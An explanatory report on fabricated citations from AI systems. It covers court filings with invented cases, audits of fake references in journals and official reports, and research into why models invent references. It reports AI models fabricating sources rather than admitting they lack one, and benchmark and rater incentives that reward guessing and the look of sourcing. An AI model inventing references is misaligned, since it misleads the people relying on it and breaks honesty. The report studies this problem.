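### Why professionals didn't check

The lawyers in these cases could have looked up the authorities, often for free. Sharp pointed out that Forey could have searched the National Archives' free website or gone to a law library. Schwartz knew of free sites where anyone can find a decision by typing in its citation. A reader checking a medical summary, by contrast, may face a paywall.

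More often, each person relied on someone else. LoDuca read Schwartz's filing in *Mata* for style but didn't open any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client's research. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without rechecking it. An extra signature or reviewer adds little protection if everyone assumes someone else has read the sources.

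Schwartz is a partial exception, because he did look for *Varghese*. When he couldn't find it, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, since it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. Asking ChatGPT about the case couldn't confirm that it existed, because the same system had invented it.

Several of those caught argued that the fake citations hardly mattered because the law they had stated was correct. Forey's side compared them to a tin with the wrong label and the right contents. Williams made a similar point in Mississippi. Aycock answered with another judge's view that being right in such circumstances is pure luck, and that leniency would encourage lawyers who already feel sure of their conclusions to skip checking their citations. The opposing side also has to spend time and money searching for cases that don't exist, whether or not the argument is sound.

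These cases probably overrepresent careless users, since lawyers who check their citations remove the fakes before filing and never appear in the database. They also come from court, where an opponent gains by finding a mistake. Most research summaries have no such reader, but academic references do sometimes end up in court. Sharp cites a Minnesota lawsuit over deepfakes in which an expert on AI and misinformation used AI to draft a report that cited nonexistent academic articles.

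## How many invented references have entered research papers and official reports?

Journal articles have no opposing lawyer to check their citations, so an invented reference can stay in print until someone happens to notice it. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognize the reference, according to *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026). Its title resembled one of his preprints (papers posted online before peer review), but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the paper in March.

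### Two audits with very different totals

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, describes an audit of 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. They contained 125.6 million references, and the researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number.

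Their software fetched the record for each number, compared it with the reference, and discarded mismatches caused by the file format. A language model then set aside references that merely garbled a real title, such as one that shortened a long title to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The researchers searched four indexes for the remaining titles and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the indexes had it.

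The letter reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. For 2025 the figure was one in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. The letter also reports a more than twelvefold rise, which appears to refer to fabricated references per 10,000 papers (about 4 in 2023 and 51.3 at the end of 2025), since the share of affected papers rose about tenfold. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

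Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 flagged references are real works. They couldn't tell from this check how many fabrications the system had missed.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate a far larger total of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone. They collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). (This is a different team from Zhao, Tang and Qian, who tested models with date limits.)

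The researchers looked up each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

Some real references still failed to match, as they had before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier unmatched rate as the normal level of error and counted only the excess. If the rate rose from 1% to 1.3%, for example, they would estimate that 0.3% of references were fabricated. This method estimates how many references are fabricated but does not identify which ones. By August 2025 the excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv.

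The wider coverage explains little of the gap between the two totals. For August 2025 alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central, about twice what Topaz and colleagues found in the archive's open-access part in three years. The PubMed Central papers in the larger audit had about 51 references each, so the estimated number of fabrications per paper is

$$0.27\% \times \frac{19{,}245{,}787}{374{,}807} \approx 0.14$$

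That is about 1,390 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the rate of 51.3 in the *Lancet* letter.

The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. They describe most of these as websites, books and other unindexed sources, but an article that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so many fabrications were probably excluded too. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggests that publishers or the archive add most of the numbers automatically. If so, the audit could detect a fabricated reference only when software had wrongly given it another article's number. Badalova and Mayr (2026) state in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the audit also covered references with only a DOI, which would have caught more fabrications, but the letter mentions only PubMed numbers.

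The larger estimate could be too high. It counts any growth in unmatched references as fabrication, even if some came from real works missing from the indexes. It also scales up a 10% sample of PubMed Central and assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

### Counts of affected papers

*Nature*'s news team provides a partial check on both audits, because its reporters looked up references by hand. Naddaf and Quill report that the company Grounded AI ran its citation checker on about 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers. The reporters examined the 100 most suspicious and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. The references in another 22 were genuine, and 13 cases were unclear. The 65 publications are about 1.6% of the sample. If the same share holds for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications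 of 2025, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference.

That share is about seven times the *Lancet* letter's figure for 2025, which suggests that the letter's count is much too low, though the *Nature* sample covered all subjects. The larger audit implies a much higher share. If affected papers contain 1.4 fabrications on average, as in the *Lancet* count, the audit's 0.14 per paper means that about 10% of papers are affected. The *Nature* sample could reach 10% only if nearly all of the few hundred other publications that Grounded AI's tool flagged as risky also had a fabricated reference. The true rate in journals is probably between the two audits' figures.

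Computer science has higher confirmed rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers that cited a title with no close match in several indexes. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first one in each paper that they judged nonexistent. They found such a reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, which together make up a tenth of the flagged papers.

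| Count | Coverage | 2025 papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine, references with PubMed numbers | 0.22% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences | 2.6% (0.3% in 2024) |

The software considered only references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publications, so the 2.6% may be too low. But the researchers counted a reference as nonexistent if a similar paper existed but at least two details were wrong, so some cases may be bibliographic errors. Naddaf and Quill cite another analysis that found unverifiable or reworded references in 2% to 6% of papers at four other computer-science conferences in 2025.

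GPTZero, which sells detection software, found over 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), says at least 53 papers were affected.

The numbers are lower in research on computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirms 30 fabricated references among 464 candidates. The number in the proceedings of one conference, SIGCSE TS, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 gives the title and venue of a real paper but credits it to prominent researchers who had nothing to do with it. Zhao and colleagues would have counted that reference as real because they checked only titles.

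### A few fakes among real references

Most affected papers contain very few fabrications. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers (91%) had one or two. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think authors ask a model for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and keep some without checking. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the cases with one or two fakes were probably honest mistakes of this kind.

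Some papers are much worse. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 article on a urinary surgery technique in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the article's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. In one surgical journal, 11 papers with the same two core authors contained 15 fabricated references. The papers covered subjects as varied as gene editing and gut microbes. They look like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of low-quality or fraudulent papers.

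Neither audit can prove that a language model wrote any particular reference, but the indirect evidence is fairly strong. Across arXiv's subfields, the fabrication rate correlates with estimated use of language models in writing, with a coefficient of 0.44. Researchers whose arXiv papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those who wrote comparable papers. Less experienced researchers may be keener to use AI and less likely to notice that a paper in their field doesn't exist.

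Both teams found the sharpest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the time journals take to publish. But arXiv posts papers before peer review, and its rate of invented references rose sharply at the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically. These tools invent references less often than models answering from memory, so they could explain the rise only if researchers relied on them for far more citations.

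### What editors catch

Editors see many more fabricated references than readers do. Alison Johnston, co-editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI reports that its tool flags roughly ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, which suggests publishers stop a large share of them before publication.

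Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the suspected fabrications were still there. This is compatible with the earlier, more encouraging finding because journals had accepted all 2,241 papers. Journals may reject many manuscripts with invented references but seldom remove such references from the papers they publish. The 85.3% may also include some real references that were missing from the indexes, which authors had no reason to remove.

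An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references in papers submitted to arXiv get past moderators, who screen papers but don't peer-review them. The moderators weren't checking reference lists, but the papers they rejected for other reasons had about 4.5 times the fabrication rate of those they accepted.

### Official and commissioned reports

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the first author of one, said she hadn't written it. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government replaced the references. Zhao and colleagues cite the report as an example of AI-invented content in government policy.

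Later that year, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited nonexistent works, including a book credited to a colleague of his. The Associated Press reported that it also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version kept the same recommendations and disclosed that the firm had used a GPT-4o system.

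According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), a federal judge found in a 2026 case that the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. The false citations appeared where the law required evidence and none was available.

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI hallucinations caused trouble for governments. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity. A KPMG report on AI also contained AI hallucinations, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026).

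These cases came to light one at a time, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in government reports than in science, since government has no comparable system for checking claims, but they didn't measure this. When a government report cites a journal article, anyone can look up the article in the same indexes that the auditors used.

### What happens to the authors

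In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output (announcement reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence could be an invented reference or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the ban, arXiv may require the author's work to pass peer review before submission, typically until they have submitted three such papers. Co-authors normally share the penalty, though arXiv wouldn't suspend every member of a physics collaboration with thousands of authors.

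According to Heise, authors get no warning, but a moderator must confirm the violation, and authors can appeal. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the rule but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two papers a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026).

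Conferences have mostly chosen to reject papers with invented references. ICLR treats such references as a breach of its code of ethics. GPTZero's software screened over 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The organizers rejected those with confirmed fabrications but declined to say how many.

In 2026, ACL rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after senior organizers confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent works. GPTZero, which checks references for EMNLP 2026, says a single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection and bar all of a paper's authors from that year's conference and the next. The NeurIPS board responded to the fabricated references in its 2025 papers by saying it was monitoring developments.

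Journals' responses vary more. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the conclusions aren't affected. Johnston doesn't let authors resubmit the work to her journal.

Editors disagree about whether to retract published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that journals should retract all of them, partly to make other authors more careful. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabrications are central to its conclusions, and correct the rest. The ethicists Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik make a similar distinction. They argue that references serve as data in a literature review, so inventing one that supports the findings amounts to fabricating data. On that view,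 it's worrying that the *Lancet* audit found papers with invented references to be 57% more common among reviews than among other articles.

### Invented references that get cited again

Google Scholar includes entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of unmatched references that already had such entries was growing, and had risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Someone who looks up a fabricated reference may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm it.

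Some invented titles seem to appear in more than one paper, but the entries don't show how they got there. One author may have copied another's reference list, or a model may have given two authors the same invented title. Zhao and colleagues probably undercount these titles, because their method accepts a work as real if Google Scholar has consistent evidence that several papers cite it. They warn that future models will learn the fabrications from open-access papers, though they didn't test this.

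Repeated citation also makes it harder to decide who is at fault. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can pick up an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They therefore oppose immediate penalties based on an invented reference alone, and would rather give authors tools to check their references before submitting.

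## Why does a model invent a reference instead of saying that it has none?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek named a 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Meta's Llama named a 2007 MIT thesis on learning to play games. All three titles and years were wrong, though each title was plausible for a machine learning researcher.

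The simplest explanation for the wrong titles is that the chatbots lacked the information, but that doesn't explain why they gave titles instead of saying they didn't know.

### Completing a reference word by word

A model writes a reference one word or part of a word at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, picks a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats. For a famous paper, nearly all the probability falls on a single continuation, such as "Need" after "Attention Is All You".

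Suppose a user asks for a paper on seizures after a rare type of stroke, and the relevant article appeared once in the training text, or never. The reference has to start with a surname, so the model picks one of several neurologists whose names appeared near such words in training. The names of that neurologist's usual co-authors then become likely, as do titles that combine the topic with a stock phrase such as "a retrospective cohort study". The model completes the reference with a neurology journal and a recent year. Each choice fits the ones before it, but no step compares the result with a list of real papers. In the training text, writers also almost never interrupt a reference list to admit that they can't recall a source, so another plausible word is nearly always more likely than an admission.

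Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, measured which parts of a reference go wrong. They had nine fairly small models write 108,000 references from memory on 50 topics in computer science. They checked each part against the OpenAlex index, and a language model with web search rechecked the doubtful ones. When asked for 15 references, the best model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gave the right title 40% of the time, the right year 41% and the right venue 39%, but the right authors only 13%. A model that guesses will sometimes get the year right by chance, but almost never a list of several names.

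Only 8% of that model's references were entirely right. If the parts of a reference had failed independently, the figure would have been below 1%, so the parts tend to be right together. That fits a model that has retained some papers fairly well and fills in most of the details for the rest.

The model's score of 53.5% for correct DOIs looks too high, because it is higher than the score for titles even though a DOI belongs to a single paper. The checking software looked up records by DOI first, so it may have counted a DOI as right when it led to a real paper other than the one named.

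Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. Qwen3-30B-Instruct got 55% of titles right when asked for five references, but only 34% when asked for 15. Chen and colleagues think models first list the papers they recall best and then continue with weaker guesses. Xu and colleagues found no consistent rise in fabrication between 10 and 30 references, so most of the decline in accuracy may come early in the list.

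The test also included the base model behind Qwen3-30B-Instruct. When asked for 15 references per request, the base model got 2.3% of them entirely right, compared with 3.1% for the post-trained version. A model can therefore produce many wrong references without any preference training. The comparison can't show whether post-training changes how often a model says it has no reference, because every model had to fill in a form with a title, authors, venue, year and DOI.

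### Facts the model has never seen

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that pretraining leads a model to state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the example of references to nonexistent articles.

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that no pattern in the data can predict. It makes several assumptions:

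- Each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it.
- The training text contains no errors, though it may contain admissions of ignorance.
- Questions come up as often in use as they do in the training text.

The result also depends on how well calibrated the model is, as measured by the calibration gap, δ. For the set of statements to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements in the set and how often they occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when the gap is large, simply scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's training score.

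A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training text. The singleton rate, *s*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the total number of training statements. For example, if ten statements give Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice and two other people's once each, *s* is 2/10, or 20%. *W* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

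$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million training statements and no calibration gap, the bound is

$$20\% - 0.5\% - 1.5\% = 18\%$$

With only one million statements, the third term grows to 11.8% and the bound falls to about 8%.

The theorem uses the number of singletons to estimate how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, about a fifth of future catches will probably be new species. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in training appear only once, about a fifth of future questions will probably concern birthdays that never appeared, and a guess at one of those has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The model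 could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but it would then imitate its training text poorly, because people usually state birthdays there.

References only partly meet these assumptions. Researchers tend to publish on the same subjects and in the same journals, so a reference is more predictable than a birthday. More importantly, many papers appear in the training text several times, because indexes and other papers' reference lists repeat their details. A paper that appears five times isn't a singleton, so the bound doesn't imply that a model will get it wrong.

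Errors on such papers fit another cause that Kalai and colleagues discuss, which is that a model can't represent the pattern or has fitted it badly. In their extreme example, a model that sees only the last two words can't tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it gets at least half of such sentences wrong, however much text it trains on. Model size mattered in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, where the largest Qwen3 model named far more real papers than the smallest.

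Kalai and colleagues stress that the bound applies to base models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, also concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer when uncertain. Developers train models further after pretraining, so the bound alone can't explain why finished assistants still guess.

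### What tests reward

For that, Kalai and colleagues turn to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would earn

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and declining would be better. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%.

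Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers choose training methods and models by their scores on such tests, which favors models that guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline.

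The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

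Kalai and colleagues then gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

They also tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if its answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the remedy improved the score at every penalty.

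These experiments show that current models guess too readily and that scoring models on accuracy discourages fixing this. They don't show that such scoring caused the guessing, which would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model declines to answer, but the study doesn't establish which rewards commercial developers have used.

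The grading argument also explains some fabricated references better than others. If a model half remembers a paper, guessing has a real chance of earning the point. If it has to make up the whole reference, the chance might be one in a thousand, so a guess is worth 0.001 points on average, compared with 0 for declining. With almost no incentive to guess, the argument works only if we also assume that the model carries over a habit of guessing it learned on easier questions.

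The argument also doesn't depend on graders failing to check sources, since it assumes they know the right answer and give no credit for a convincing fake. Guessing scores better on average only because declining to answer gets no credit either.

### A circuit that declines by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, decline to answer. They built an easier-to-interpret stand-in for the model, made of 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced which features activate or suppress others as it produces an answer. They then tested their findings by changing the same features in the original model.

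When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declines to answer because the name is unfamiliar. A group of "can't answer" features produces this refusal. Any user question seems to activate these features, so the model declines by default. When the user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers. When Lindsey and colleagues switched on the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

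They found the same pattern when they asked for research papers. When they requested one by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. For the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

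On this account, a model is most likely to invent a reference when it has seen the author or subject often but not the paper. A completely unfamiliar name would leave the default in place. This would help explain why GPT-4o, in the test by Linardon and colleagues, invented so many references on binge eating disorder, which has a familiar name but less literature than depression. However, nobody seems to have traced the circuit for such requests.

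The evidence comes from a few chosen examples in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They had to change the features by large amounts to affect the answers, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the Michael Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Another post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking the model to play a child increases the activation of an "I don't know" feature even on a question the model can normally answer, so that feature doesn't depend on knowledge alone.

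In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with and without answers. They compared how likely the models were to start answering with how likely they were to start declining. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the models were more likely to start answering than to start declining.

Typically, about 5% of a model's components largely determined whether it leaned toward answering a question or declining. The components that favored answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that favored declining were mostly in later layers and often too weak to reverse the result. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the components that favored declining by 1,000, the models leaned toward answering some unanswerable questions.

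The components held more information than the models used. A small classifier that read their activity correctly judged whether a question was answerable 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own leanings. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call the problem a failure of control rather than knowledge. Their account differs from Anthropic's, in which declining is the default and familiarity overrides it. In both accounts, though, a model can answer despite having a sign that it should decline. None of the study's questions asked for references, so the 27% does not measure how often models invent them.

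### Neurons linked to wrong references

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of wrong references inside one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each part of a reference, they trained a simple classifier to tell right from wrong using the model's internal activity on the words of that part. Given one right and one wrong example, these classifiers ranked them correctly 81% to 92% of the time. A classifier trained on one part did little better than chance on another, so the model has no single internal sign that a reference is false.

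The classifiers processed references that the model had already written, so their results don't show that the signal was present before the model generated the words. They may also have picked up other differences between right and wrong references, such as how famous the papers were.

The researchers then searched the model's 1.77 million neurons for those whose activity best predicted errors in each part. They kept between 30 neurons (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles) and had the model write new references with the activity of those neurons switched off or multiplied by four. The table shows how often each part was right when they changed the neurons linked to it.

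| Part | Unchanged | Switched off | Multiplied by four | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons improved titles and authors, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues slightly worse. Each test covered only about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references and could be due to chance.

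Amplifying the neurons fourfold had much larger effects, but Chen and colleagues did not test random neurons the same way. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than specific control over whether the model invents titles. The study gives fairly good evidence that wrong references leave traces inside this model, but much weaker evidence that particular neurons cause them.

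### How a real page ends up behind the wrong claim

A search-augmented model can draw on retrieved text, so its errors need other explanations. The best-studied one is that the model writes a sentence first and finds a citation for it afterwards. Some products are designed to work this way. Even Command R+, which Wallat and colleagues chose because it seemed less prone to the problem, follows a template in which it writes an answer without citations and then a version with them.

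If the model picks a citation by matching words in the sentence to words in a passage, it can easily pick a passage that doesn't support the sentence. For the claim that people who walk 8,000 steps a day have 40% fewer strokes, it might cite any page that mentions strokes and 8,000 steps.

Wallat and colleagues' planted-word test gives this idea some support. Their figure of 57% was for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and the figure for passages chosen at random was 12%. Shared words therefore seem to attract citations mainly to pages on the same subject. This could be one reason most of the citations Onweller and colleagues checked led to pages on the right subject, while far fewer led to pages that supported the facts.

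Wallat and colleagues also report 55% for passages that the model had already cited for something else, but the model might have made some of those citations anyway. Khan and Bhuyan found that their model always cited such passages somewhere in the answer, even without planted words. On their main measure, citations followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases with Wikipedia passages, but in only 3% with ordinary web text, which is closer to what commercial search products use.

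Both studies found that copying a few words into a passage can change which passage the model cites. It is conjecture that the model had produced the answer from memory, because a passage supporting the answer was also available. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a model told to answer from the passages may instead simply be following instructions when it cites the one containing the copied words. They did not check by hand how often this was the case.

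*Merging passages.* A model may also combine facts from several pages and cite only one of them. It receives all the retrieved pages as one long input and has to keep track of which figure came from which page. If one page reports 14% fewer strokes in women and another reports 40% fewer in men, the model can swap the figures, or get both right but cite only one of the pages. This explanation is plausible and fits the lower accuracy that Onweller and colleagues found when agents searched more, but it remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving models pairs of pages that differ only in such details and counting how often the models swap them.

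A model can predict a web address in the same way as it predicts a journal reference, because many addresses consist of a site's name, a date and a few words from the title. Rao and colleagues measured how many links lead nowhere and have no archived copy, but could only infer that the models had made them up. Jeong's test provides more direct evidence that a model can make up an identifier, because GLM-5.1 supplied nonexistent clinical trial numbers from memory. A product can prevent made-up addresses by having the model cite a passage by number and letting software insert the address.

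### What missing knowledge leaves unexplained

A lack of knowledge explains much of what researchers see when models answer from memory. Models invent more references on obscure subjects and recent work, small models invent more than large ones, and later references in a list are worse than the first few. In each case the model has less information to draw on.

A lack of knowledge is not enough to make a model decline to give a reference. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest fabrication rate, declined about half the time, while Ministral 3B, which had the highest, rarely declined. Ministral almost certainly knew less of the literature than Opus, so the difference must come from what the models do when they lack an answer.

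The four models that Khan and Bhuyan tested had only 7 billion parameters each, but they often declined to answer. Khan and Bhuyan had told them to say "I don't know" if the five passages they were given didn't contain the answer. Seifi and Seyfi told three much larger models to avoid fabrication but also asked for ten references, and the models still invented many. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, since it is easier to notice that an answer is missing from five passages than from memory. A more informative test would be to ask the same models for the same references with and without an explicit option to give fewer.

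Missing knowledge is least likely to explain the error when a model has retrieved a page and then misreports it. The model may have seen only an abstract or a search snippet and filled in the rest from memory. But if the whole page was in its input, the error must have come from how the model used the page or chose what to cite.

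## Do graders reward the appearance of sourcing?

Training might explain bad citations that missing knowledge can't, if the people or programs that grade answers reward references without opening them. This would require that citations raise graders' ratings, and that bad citations raise them about as much as good ones. Even if both are true, developers' training may not cause models to produce bad citations.

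Liu and colleagues audited four AI search engines in 2023 and found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentences they were attached to, while citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The more helpful people found the answers, the less accurate the citations tended to be, with a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. A correlation that strong probably reflects differences among the four products more than among individual answers.

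The answers with worse citations may have appealed to raters for reasons other than the citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some products copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but filled their answers with sentences that had little to do with the question. Even so, a developer who trained only on helpfulness ratings would have favored the kind of answer that had worse citations.

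### Votes from the public

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 search-augmented models through a public website between March and May 2025. A user asked a question, two anonymous models answered it side by side, and the user could vote for the better answer.

To find out what voters liked, they used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. It gives each contestant a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely one is to beat the other. Researchers can add features of the answers, such as the number of citations. Each feature then gets a coefficient, which measures how the odds of winning change when an answer has more of that feature than its rival. Zero means no association. A coefficient of 0.29 means that an advantage of one unit multiplies the odds by about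 1.34, so an answer that would otherwise have an even chance wins about 57% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.29}} \approx 0.57$$

A unit is a step on a normalized scale, not one extra citation.

Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209). The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was almost the same for irrelevant citations (0.27) as for supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

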